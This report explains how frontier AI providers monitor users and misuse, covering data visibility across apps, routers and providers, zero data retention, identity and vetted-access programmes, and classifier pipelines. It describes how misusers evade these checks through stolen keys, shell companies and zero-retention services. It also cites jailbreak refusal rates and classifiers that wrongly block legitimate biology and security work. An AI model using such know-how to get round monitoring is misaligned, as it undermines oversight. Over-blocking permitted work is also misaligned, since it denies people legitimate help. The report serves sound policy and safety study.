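# Monitoring who uses, builds and misuses frontier AI models

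## Who can see AI use, and what each of them sees

Monitoring AI use means finding out who uses AI models, who builds them, and what they do with them. Companies do most of it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It normally runs in a data centre and users reach it over the internet, so each request passes through the company that runs the model and often through several others. Visibility is what a company, a government or an outside researcher can know about who uses or builds AI models and for what.

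Monitoring covers those who use AI models, build them or misuse them, and each group leaves different traces. Users leave accounts, payments and conversations. Organisations that build models leave orders for chips, or weeks of heavy computing on rented machines. Misusers are the hardest to pick out, since they are also users or builders and look like everyone else until someone reads what they typed or links their accounts. One organisation can belong to all three groups. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes how Alibaba, which builds the rival Qwen models, used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training material.

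### One request, from the user to the data centre

Suppose a programmer at a small firm asks a coding app to fix a bug in the firm's payment software. The app has no model of its own, so it sends the request and the relevant files to a routing service, which forwards them to a model provider, the company that runs the model. The provider may run the model on a cloud company's chips.

The app has the most information about the programmer, including the login, the email address and usually the payment card. It also handles the full request and answer. The company behind the app decides how much of this data to keep. According to *AI Privacy*, the company behind the code editor Zed keeps no prompts or code by default and requires the same of the model providers it uses, except for certain models whose providers insist on keeping records.

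The provider sees less of the programmer than the app does. Its customer is the app, and requests from all the app's users arrive under the app's own key to the API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends but does not require that apps attach a stable identifier for each user, made by scrambling an email address or internal ID so that OpenAI never receives the original. The identifier lets a provider act against one abusive user without affecting the rest of the app. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, the documentation for a gateway that passes the identifiers on to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, promotes them for this reason. Some apps instead withhold information about their users. The search company DuckDuckGo removes users' network addresses before forwarding their chats, so the providers see only requests from DuckDuckGo.

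A routing service gives an app access to many providers' models through one account. One such service, OpenRouter, stores metadata for every request, such as its length and how long the answer took. It also keeps prompts and answers if the customer opts in or if its screening flags possible child sexual abuse material. Customers who let OpenRouter use this data to improve its product get a 1% discount. For some models, OpenRouter may also keep prompts and answers to prevent abuse. Each provider applies its own rules, as OpenRouter warns, so a provider may keep a prompt for weeks even if OpenRouter discards it immediately.

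The model provider has the widest view. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock. All four count the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in each request and link the count to an account. They separately count the tokens a model uses for reasoning, which gives a rough measure of how much reasoning it did. Providers often keep the content of requests and answers too. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These may contain prompts, answers and the results of classifiers, which are programs that sort requests into categories such as likely misuse. Google's standard period is 90 days, according to Ansari.

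Ansari distinguishes an authenticated account from a full identity check, because a provider can know which account an API key belongs to without knowing who is using it. In one campaign that Anthropic investigated, a politically motivated hacker used only stolen API keys for a month, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. Similarly, location records show the region to which the provider routed a request but do not prove which chip processed it.

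Coding assistants also run commands, edit files and search the web, and who sees these tool calls depends on where the tool runs. Anthropic's *API and data retention* distinguishes tools that run on the customer's machines from tools on Anthropic's own servers, such as code-execution containers, whose data the company may hold for up to 30 days. When a tool runs on the programmer's machine, the provider sees the command the model wrote and whatever output the app sends back, but not what else the command touched. Tools that belong to outside companies add more observers, with their own retention rules.

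A cloud company can act as a compute provider or as a host. As a compute provider, it rents out chips and can see the tenant's identity, payments and pattern of computing, including how many chips the tenant uses, for how long and how steadily. These records show little about any single request but are much better evidence of who is training a large model, which is why Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed customer checks at compute providers in 2023. As a host, it offers another developer's model through its own service and may hold the content of users' exchanges with the model when the developer does not. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud company processes the data, and Anthropic refers customers to that company's retention policy.

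### What zero data retention takes away

Many business customers do not want a provider to keep their requests. Under zero data retention, the provider processes the request, returns the answer and stores neither. Classifiers can still check the text as it passes through the provider's machines, but investigators have no record to review later.

The companies still keep a good deal of data under this arrangement. Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results for these customers and may hold flagged requests and answers for up to two years. OpenAI's version covers only customer content, which the company treats as separate from account details, usage statistics and billing. Some features also fall outside the arrangement. Anthropic's version doesn't cover data from code execution or batch jobs, and customers who use these features generally get no error message warning them.

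Zero data retention makes misuse harder to catch mainly because the provider can't compare one request with another. OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing safety systems for these customers assess each interaction on its own, while some serious risks appear only across several. OpenAI still keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, so that it can review and report them.

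Some users have exploited the gap. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The investigation that followed led to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform ran its traffic through US infrastructure and used a zero-retention service to hide the content. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm.

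Anthropic and OpenAI responded differently at first. From 9 June 2026 Anthropic required business customers of its strongest models to accept 30 days' data retention, including customers who use the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. In August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's rule. The content stays in storage that the customer controls, or at OpenAI encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests, and OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert.

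Anthropic followed in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the alerts go to the customer, whose own security staff have to deal with them. Alerts that only the customer reads are useful when an employee abuses the firm's account but much less so when the firm itself is the abuser, so preventing that abuse depends heavily on which customers the provider admits.

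### Open-weight models

Retention rules don't affect models that run on the user's own hardware. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note that people can use and modify such models without oversight by the original developer. In November 2025 they estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If a company hosts an open-weight model for others, that company is the provider and can see what any provider sees, but if users run the model themselves, there is no provider to see what they do with it.

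A case from Mali shows the limits of what an AI developer can see. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to write a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, designed to monitor roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic found the engineering work and banned the account. The finished platform runs on local models on its operator's premises, so the ban had no effect on it.

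The table gives the usual position at each layer; individual contracts differ.

| Party | Identity and payment | Metadata and computing pattern | Content and tool calls | What zero data retention removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App | Login, email, usually a payment card | Time, network address and volume for each user | Full requests and answers; tools on the user's machine | Nothing at the app, which sets its own rules |
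| Routing service | The app's account, seldom its users | Length and timing of every request | Handles all content; OpenRouter stores it by opt-in or for safety | No metadata; a zero-retention setting screens out providers that keep content |
| Model provider | API account and billing; a user identifier if the app sends one | Tokens, reasoning effort, region, timing | Requests, answers, classifier results, tools on its own servers | Stored requests and answers, except flagged ones |
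| Cloud company hosting a model | Cloud account and billing | Much the same as a model provider | Content in its own environment | Depends on the cloud company's terms |
| Compute provider renting out chips | The tenant's account and billing | Number of chips, hours, steadiness of load | Normally none | Nothing, since it keeps no requests |
| Open-weight model on the user's own hardware | No outside party sees any | No outside party sees any | No outside party sees any | Nothing, since there is no provider |

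### Know-your-customer checks in banking

Much of the thinking about how to monitor AI customers comes from banking. Banks use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who a customer is and what risk the customer poses. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety, describes the closely related practice of customer due diligence as gathering information about who uses a service and for what purpose, to reduce financial crime. When a trading company wants to open an account, the steps are roughly as follows.

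1. The bank identifies the customer. It checks the company's registration papers and the identity documents of the people who will operate the account.
2. It looks for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. Without this step a criminal could bank through a company registered in a cousin's name.
3. It rates the risk from such things as the countries involved, the line of business and the payments that the customer expects to make. A riskier customer has to answer more questions.
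4. It monitors the account and compares actual payments with the expected pattern.
5. If something looks wrong and the customer's explanation does not settle it, the bank reports its suspicion to the authorities, a practice that some people want AI companies to copy.

AI providers resemble banks in some respects. Both deal with the same customers repeatedly and can learn what is normal for each. Both also serve people they never meet, through intermediaries, and have trouble identifying hidden owners. Anthropic reports, for example, that the Chinese developer MiniMax ran a reselling service for American models through a shell company with no obvious link to its parent.

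The comparison with monitoring payments doesn't hold for the content being inspected. A payment has an amount, a sender and a recipient, but a request to a model may be a love letter, a patient's history or a company's source code, so inspecting it means reading someone's speech or work. Ansari adds that the scale also differs, because requests to a model are small, very numerous and often come from software.

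Harm is also seldom visible in a single exchange. Banks face a similar problem when money launderers split up payments, but they can add up the amounts. When a China-based studio used Claude to play invented people on more than 20 dating apps, the model produced about 2.36 million messages in two weeks under instructions that looked like ordinary role-play. No single conversation showed that the apps advertised these characters as human or that users were paying to talk to them.

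### Why governments depend on companies

Governments do not directly see the requests people send to AI models. They learn about them from what companies tell them, what the law lets them demand, and what their own investigators find. The rules that Ansari surveys do little to change this. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a US order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. Neither threshold creates duties for inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests. A regulator can therefore know that a powerful model exists but almost nothing about who uses it.

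Weapons programmes are the clearest example of what providers can add. Anthropic points out that in the past, governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators uncovered such work by piecing together recovered hardware and public sources. In 2026 the company identified a group in northern Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a guided rocket, the test apparently failed, and within hours its members asked Claude why. An outside investigator probably would not even have learned of the launch. Anthropic concludes that providers will keep gaining "threat-relevant visibility into real-world use that even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack".

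There is good reason to believe this, but also some reason for caution. Anthropic chose which cases to publish, outsiders cannot check the logs behind them, and Anthropic uses the same report to argue for data retention that some of its customers dislike. A provider also sees only part of what its users are doing. Anthropic describes its view of the wider Yemeni programme as limited, and it loses sight of propaganda campaigns once the material leaves Claude and is released to the public. It found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic only after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group of outside investigators.

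A government that relies on a provider's records has to trust the provider. Ansari rates twenty ways of monitoring and controlling models in use and finds that companies already run the technical basis for fifteen. Those ratings assume a cooperative company serving users of low or moderate skill. Ansari rates none of the twenty as adequate against a state that runs the model itself and wants to hide its activity.

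## Checking customers' identity and vetting them for wider access

A model provider may start out knowing only a customer's email address and card number. OpenAI and Anthropic now also ask some customers for a passport or driving licence, and they ask companies for registration details. This information helps them decide who may keep an account and who gets access to a model's dual-use abilities. These abilities, such as writing code that exploits a software flaw, can serve both legitimate and harmful ends.

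### An identity check from trigger to result

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains when and how Claude users must verify their identity. Anthropic asks for verification when a user tries to open a feature that requires it, or when a routine integrity check picks out the account. The user then photographs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, screenshots, digital licences or student cards.

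The user may also have to take a live selfie. This should confirm that the person presenting the document is its rightful holder, according to Mobile ID World's *Anthropic Adds Mobile ID Verification for Claude via Persona*. The software also tests for liveness, which means it checks that the camera is pointed at a person, not a picture of one.

Persona, an outside verification firm, runs these tests and keeps the images for a period that Anthropic sets. Anthropic can open a record on Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal, but does not copy the images to its own systems. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* quotes the privacy policy, which says the data collected may include the document number, the date of birth, a facial geometry template (a numerical map of the face) and the result, such as whether the user is old enough.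 Anthropic needs little more than the result to run its service. Storing the documents and face maps creates a privacy risk, because people cannot change their faces if the data leaks.

A user who fails Anthropic's identity check can try again, usually with a better photograph, and can then ask Anthropic to review the case. OpenAI offers less recourse, since it does not manually override results or explain individual decisions, according to its *API Organization Verification*, though some users may be able to retry or appeal.

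Passing an identity check shows that, at one moment, a living person who matched a genuine-looking document controlled the account. This makes it harder for one person to open fifty accounts, and it gives investigators a name to start from. A fraudster with a valid passport can still pass, because the check doesn't test intent. Someone else may also use the account later, since the holder may lend the login to a colleague, sell it to a reseller or lose it to a thief. The hacker with the stolen API keys would have looked just as legitimate if every key's owner had passed a check.

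Businesses go through a different check. OpenAI may ask for an organisation's legal name, address, tax or registration number, official documents and evidence that the applicant is allowed to act for it. OpenAI may compare these with public registers and screen the organisation for risk. If the organisation passes, OpenAI knows that it exists and authorised the applicant, but may still not know who owns it.

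### Who has to show a document

In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify their identity before using its most advanced models through the API. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that one identity document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. The benefits were modest at first. According to an OpenAI help text quoted in the developer forum thread *Need verification for o3 streaming despite being Tier 5?*, verified organisations would get word-by-word output from the o3 model and summaries of several models' reasoning. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, the research firm Forrester expected OpenAI to use the check to block developers from rogue countries and to tie each developer to a single organisation.

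OpenAI has since tightened the limit. A person may now verify only one account or organisation, the limit does not reset, and further attempts may lead to a block. This makes it harder for one person to front for many companies, but it also affects people who legitimately have two roles. In the forum thread *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, a business owner had used an ID to verify a personal account and then could not verify the company, which needed the newest models. The advice was to find another ID or wait 90 days, but waiting would not help under the present rule.

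OpenAI says less about what prompts an identity check for ordinary ChatGPT users. Its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company occasionally asks for a government ID to establish eligibility and makes no exceptions.

Anthropic began limited identity checks in April 2026 and added a section on verification data to its privacy policy from 8 July. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the change covers only consumer accounts (the Free, Pro and Max plans). Press accounts differ on how many of these users should expect a request. Techzine (2026) reported that any of them might get one. In *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), SC Media reported a spokesperson's statement that the checks applied only to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. According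 to Business Today (2026), a spokesperson told reporters in April that the checks followed signs of fraud or abuse.

Accounts differ partly because some describe what Anthropic did and others what it reserved the right to do. Miami Herald's *Anthropic doubles down on safety with Claude ID checks* compared the "small subset" statement with the company's own wording, which also allows routine checks, and pointed out that a routine check is not an appeal. Techzine suggested another motive, since the US government had just barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models and identity checks might help restore access. Anthropic said the policy was unrelated to those models. Whatever the company intended in June, the narrow account is now out of date, because individuals who apply for its security programme must also verify their identity, even if nobody has flagged them.

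Age checks are separate from identity checks. Anthropic says that when it detects signs that a user is under 18, it disables the account and offers an age check through another firm, Yoti, which can estimate age from a selfie, without an identity document.

China's rules go much further than either company's. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires operators of messaging and publishing services, among others, to obtain users' real identities. Rules on synthetic media that took effect in January 2023 place a similar requirement on services that generate text, images, audio or video. A provider can check a phone number, an identity card number or a company's registration code, or use the state's online identity service. Chinese phone companies register numbers under real names, so a user who signs up by text message may never show the AI company a document. The process is quick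 but leaves users little anonymity, and people can get around it with a borrowed phone number, much as they can get around Persona with a borrowed passport.

### Everyone, suspects or users of dangerous abilities

A provider outside China can choose whom to check. If it checks everyone, it does not have to guess who is dangerous, and banned users find it harder to return. But it must then collect documents from a great many legitimate users. In April 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that about a tenth of the world's population used the company's systems. Universal checks would also exclude people without an accepted document, and a group could still get in by recruiting someone whose document raises no concerns.

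Checking identity only when an account looks suspicious spares most users, but it depends on how well the company detects suspicious activity. A misuser who is asked for identification can abandon the account and open another. The check may also fail to resolve the suspicion, since a passport won't correct a classifier that has mistaken a crime novelist for a criminal. It does help when the suspicion is about identity itself, such as when several accounts seem to belong to one person.

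Outsiders cannot easily tell how often AI companies suspect the wrong people. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. The success rate of about 3% is weak evidence that the bans were accurate, because there was only one appeal for every 28 bans. Many of the accounts with no appeal were probably disposable, but others may have belonged to people who gave up.

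The remaining option is to let anyone use the ordinary model and check only those who want access to more dangerous abilities. This puts the burden on people who benefit from the wider access, and the provider can ask them harder questions than it could ask the public. It does little against crimes that need no special ability, such as romance scams. It also depends on classifiers separating dangerous requests from ordinary ones, since someone who can get an exploit from the ordinary model has no reason to apply for wider access. Even so, it seems the best starting point for abilities that few people need and that could do great damage. OpenAI and Anthropic both use it, and still check other users when something looks suspicious.

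### Testing who controls a company

A business with valid documents may still belong to someone the provider has decided not to serve. Anthropic does not offer its services in certain regions, including China, but found that companies from those regions were using Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred organisations controlled from those regions, wherever they operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there.

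A software firm in Singapore with two Chinese corporate shareholders holding 30% each would be barred, because together they own 60%. Indirect ownership is harder to calculate. If a Beijing company owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of the Singapore firm, multiplying the stakes gives only 36%, but the Beijing company still controls the firm through the holding company. Anthropic does not specify how to calculate indirect ownership, but its broader wording about control suggests the firm would be barred. The same wording could cover a firm in which a Chinese investor holds 45% of the shares and has a contract that lets it choose the directors.

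Anthropic argues that a company controlled by an authoritarian state may be legally required to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even if its staff object. It also worries that such companies will use Claude to build competing models. Preventing this would serve Anthropic's commercial interests as well as security. The rule is also blunt, because it excludes a Chinese-owned maker of accounting software as well as a military supplier.

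Enforcing the rule takes more than a registration number. The published lists of business details that OpenAI and Anthropic request from applicants do not include shareholders' names, although OpenAI may look for them in its risk screening. Registers in many countries record only a company's direct owner, or no owner at all. MiniMax's shell company could have passed a check of its name and address.

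### Vetted access for security work

Vetted access gives customers who pass extra checks wider use of a model's dual-use abilities. Security testers were an obvious group for it, because to prove that a flaw is real they often have to write the same exploit that a criminal would. Anthropic first offered its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, to a handful of partners under Project Glasswing, and later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. OpenAI ran the Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which is now part of Daybreak.

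Since 6 October 2026 Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers. Defense Access covers tasks such as taking malware apart and confirming reported flaws. Organisations and individuals can apply, including people who hunt bugs for rewards. Red Team Access adds authorised break-ins and writing exploits, for up to 75 people in one organisation. Specialized Access is for teams of up to 25 that test systems such as power grids, flight software and interbank payment networks. A company applying for this tier has to show that it has permission to test such systems and what it can't do with Red Team Access, so running a power grid is not enough by itself to qualify.

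Anthropic wants evidence it can verify independently. A penetration-testing firm can show membership of an industry body, a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a published flaw. A smaller firm without any of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates and a redacted contract, report or client reference. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. The record of work these requirements check is better evidence of a customer's purpose than a passport, though a tester with years of honest work could still turn to crime.

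An organisation can also fail vetting for reasons unrelated to its skill. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* mentions the risks that a government could compel an organisation to share its access and that abilities could pass to someone else. Anthropic is more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

Anthropic's approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use Claude for clients must apply again for each service, and the clients may receive finished work but may not prompt the model or see its raw output. In October Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications for products built on the programme. It now accepts applications for defensive products, provided that customers can't direct the model and Anthropic can retain the data. It still doesn't accept applications for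 products in which customers write their own prompts.

Daybreak has two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, while the stronger Astra model keeps its standard safeguards. Red also reduces refusals on Astra and gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model. Customers need further approval to use its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, and can send requests to it only from network addresses they have registered. Approved customers must also turn Daybreak on in their API requests, because any request that omits the setting gets the ordinary safeguards. A firm can therefore use the same model for security tests and customer service without loosening the safeguards on customer service.

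| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Who can qualify | Individuals and organisations for Defense Access; organisations only for the two higher tiers | Individuals and organisations for Blue; organisations for Red |
| What it unlocks | Fewer blocks on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, according to tier | Fewer refusals on selected models; specialised cyber models under Red |
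| What stays off limits | Mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference | Work on systems that the customer neither owns nor has permission to test; other breaches of the usage policy |
| Data retention | Compulsory, with exemptions for some organisations | GPT-6 Cyber projects with zero data retention must use Private Safety Processing |
| Sign-in security | From 15 December 2026, phishing-resistant sign-in and no long-lived API keys, even for Defense Access | A physical security key for individuals; separate onboarding for organisations |
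| US government's role | Joint review of Specialized Access applications | Approval of the first customers for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 |

Identity checks alone don't stop a verified user's account from being stolen or shared, so OpenAI also has rules for signing in. Since 1 October 2026, individual Daybreak users have needed a hardware key, a small device that they must have with them to sign in. A passkey stored on a phone does not count. OpenAI requires a key whose secret can't be copied to another device, and it checks the key's model when the user registers it. A thief who has only the password can't get in. The owner can still lend the key to someone, but can't share it with many people at once.

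Anthropic relies more on what organisations declare about themselves. Applicants for Red Team Access attest that they run background checks, control their staff's devices and restrict outbound network traffic. Some rules are enforced automatically. API keys in the programme have had to expire within seven days, and a workspace that breaks the key rules stays inactive. If an organisation adds more people than its tier allows, every workspace loses access until the number comes down. Anthropic can't observe background checks this way, so it depends on the customer's honesty or an audit.

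Anthropic requires data retention because it can't use vetting to predict everything an approved customer will do. Some organisations are exempt and may use the programme with zero data retention for internal work. Eligible organisations will be able to use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards once Anthropic makes it generally available. On Amazon Bedrock, which does not yet support human review of safety flags, only exempt organisations can join for now.

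### Biology needs its own vetting

Approval for security work does not carry over to biology. Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards on at every tier of its cyber programme, so a verified penetration tester who asks about biological viruses faces the same blocks as any other user. OpenAI announced a separate special access programme for life scientists when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Vetted customers in fields such as biodefence could get detailed answers to dual-use questions, but the model would still refuse to help with weapons.

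Biologists may be harder to vet than security testers. A tester can show written permission from the owner of the system being tested. A biologist can show proof of employment, publications and approval from a biosafety committee, but none of these shows whether the experiment will later be used to make a vaccine or a weapon. The consequences also differ, because a company can often patch a software flaw within days, but nobody can protect people against a new virus that quickly.

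Intermediaries make the problem worse. Anthropic would have learned almost nothing about the scientists who used the platform behind the blocked chikungunya application by approving the platform itself. A biology programme would need either to vet the scientists one by one or to have something like Anthropic's rule for security services, with separate approval for each product and limits on what the platform's customers can ask.

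### Refusals, delays and lost access

Approved customers still have some requests blocked. Anthropic warns members of its programme to expect some refusals of permitted work while it tries to reduce how often its classifiers wrongly flag legitimate requests. OpenAI's systems may refuse a request, slow it down or send it to a weaker model if it looks offensive or ambiguous. A tester can't always tell which of these has happened, or whether an administrator forgot to switch access on. OpenAI asks approved customers to report clearly defensive requests that its systems block, but warns them not to send secrets or details of targets, which may leave support staff with little information for judging the request.

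Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, but says Red Team reviews are taking longer because of high demand. It has no target for Specialized Access. While they wait, applicants for a higher tier can use a lower one if they qualify for it. This helps a firm planning a test for next month, but is less useful to a tester who needs to write an exploit this week to find out whether an intruder could have got in. Criminals who have a good enough open-weight model don't have to wait for approval.

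Mistakes in the checks can also cut people off. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. It apologised and invited those users to apply again under the current rules, but didn't promise to restore their access. Its support staff can't override a verification decision. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence.

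Both companies can defend some of this strictness. If support staff could overrule a failed check, impostors would try to talk them into it, and if OpenAI explained exactly why it rejected someone, forgers would learn what to fix. But without that explanation, an honest applicant can't correct a mistake. An independent tester with no company behind them can't get Red Team Access, however good their record. The proof Anthropic requires also favours firms that already belong to the right bodies, which hurts small competitors. A sensible compromise would be a human review with a deadline, by someone who did not make the first decision.

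### When the government picks the customers

In 2026 the US government began helping to choose who gets the strongest models. An executive order in June set up a framework for vetting models for up to 30 days before release and described participation as voluntary. The same month, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to seek approval before letting any foreign national use its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. Its identity check could not easily have identified foreign nationals, because it accepts driving licences, which many countries issue to residents of any nationality.

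Two weeks later the government allowed Mythos 5 back for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On the same day, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the administration could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, also reported that OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default". The company expected a wider release within weeks.

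In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the change might last. Two people familiar with the matter said the administration was deciding which companies could use new models. According to one source, Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for software flaws, would put the White House in charge of approving those companies. That would take the choice of partners for Glasswing and Daybreak away from Anthropic and OpenAI. A White House official denied that it approves releases and said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

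The evidence for June is much stronger than for July. OpenAI itself announced that its first customers needed the administration's approval, while the claims about a permanent system came from anonymous sources. The official's statement may accurately describe the law. But Anthropic had just lost two models for weeks, and a company in that position has good reason to treat a voluntary request as an order.

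The administration had not revealed how it would vet organisations for Mythos or on what grounds, the German broadcaster DW noted. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described uncertainty about a "trusted partner" programme for early access. Fortune (2026) reported that in August the White House planned to keep its vetting framework unpublished and share it only with companies that might take part. A firm left off an unpublished list may never learn why, and a rival with better political connections may get the model first. Anthropic at least lets firms it turns down read the criteria for its own programme and apply again.

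David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, objected for a different reason. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), he warned that restricting access departed from the strategy the president had set out a year earlier for winning the AI race. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the American frontier, he argued that other countries would not follow America's restrictions.

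One reason to involve the government is that it may know that a security firm is a front for a foreign intelligence service, which no registry check would reveal. Anthropic's current rules give the government a narrower role than the July reports predicted. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, but describes no such role for the government in the two lower tiers. Glasswing members move into Specialized Access without needing new approval for current models.

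## Detecting misuse in a provider's traffic

Some misusers pass a provider's identity checks and many more never face any, so the provider has to look at its traffic to find them. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators first detect suspicious activity, then investigate it, work out who is behind it where the evidence allows, ban the accounts and finally use their findings to improve the safeguards. Their leads come from automated tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources.

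### From a flagged request to a ban

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so a misuser first has to get around those refusals. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with prompts designed to do this and obtain forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Other safeguards would have to catch the remaining 8.5%.

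Real-time classifiers check requests and answers as they pass through the provider's machines. Anthropic can run several at once, each a Claude model that looks for one type of harm, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). A classifier that checks only the answer can miss harm that is clear only in light of the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a single classifier that reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it.

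This classifier used about 50% more computing than Anthropic's earlier system, so the company put one that needed less in front of it. The first classifier checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the second. It could flag too much, because a wrong flag at this stage only used some extra computing time and the user noticed nothing. When the last classifier in such a chain flags an exchange, the provider can block the answer or, as Anthropic does with its Fable 5 model, send the request to a weaker model.

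These classifiers examine only the current conversation, so they miss patterns that extend beyond it. Metadata can reveal some of these patterns, such as an account that sends requests at the same interval day and night, or forty new accounts that share a payment card. The provider has to keep these records for weeks and compare them across accounts, but it doesn't have to read anyone's messages. But metadata is weak evidence of purpose, since forty accounts on one network may belong to a fraudster or to a school.

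An account's earlier flags can also help a provider detect misuse. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that skilled attackers could still get past models' safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. A provider that counts failed attempts may notice such a person before the tenth. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 describes an automated system that tracks each account's violations, sends warnings and can cut off repeat offenders. Astra refuses a wider range of security requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, so a mistaken flag can affect the answers a user gets later.

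Later review covers whole conversations, or several conversations by the same user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that in difficult cases involving violence or self-harm, typically no single message reveals what the user intends, but the wider conversation may. For this reason, OpenAI's systems combine safety signals from separate conversations. Reviewers can also search old logs for a pattern they have only just learned to recognise. All this requires stored content, so it is not possible under zero data retention, and it happens too late to stop the first harmful answer.

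Human investigators can weigh evidence that automated systems handle badly, such as whether the company a user claims to work for exists. They don't always wait for a flag. OpenAI's investigators, for example, have searched for accounts that might be used to defraud people. Investigators' time is scarce, and according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, only a limited subset of cases gets an in-depth investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria.

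Working out who is behind the accounts, known as attribution, usually requires evidence from outside the provider. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes banning Korean-speaking users who were trying to develop malware. Technical details from their accounts overlapped with a report by the security firm Trellix on attacks against South Korean diplomatic missions. Such an overlap supports a link but doesn't prove it, because different groups can use the same tools.

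A provider can ban an account for breaking its rules without knowing who owns the account. It can also choose a milder penalty. OpenAI's options include a warning, a block on sharing content and limits on access. Its *Transparency & content moderation* lists severity and past violations among the factors the company considers. Deciding when to ban is harder, because a ban alerts the user, who may have other accounts that investigators haven't found, but waiting lets a dangerous user keep access to the model.

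Finally, the provider uses what it has learned to change its safeguards, sometimes by loosening them. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. It then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. In tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

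### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, so it flags 950 malicious accounts and 9,999 harmless ones. Fewer than 9% of the flagged accounts are malicious, despite the low false positive rate.

Human reviewers then examine all 10,949 flagged accounts. They correctly identify 90% of the malicious accounts (855) and wrongly judge 1% of the harmless ones (about 100) to be malicious. If the provider bans every account judged malicious, roughly 90% of the bans are right. At 15 minutes a case, the review takes about 2,700 hours, or a week's work for nearly 70 people.

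The second column shows what happens if malicious accounts are ten times rarer and nothing else changes.

| | 1,000 malicious accounts | 100 malicious accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious accounts flagged | 950 | 95 |
| Harmless accounts flagged | 9,999 | About 10,000 |
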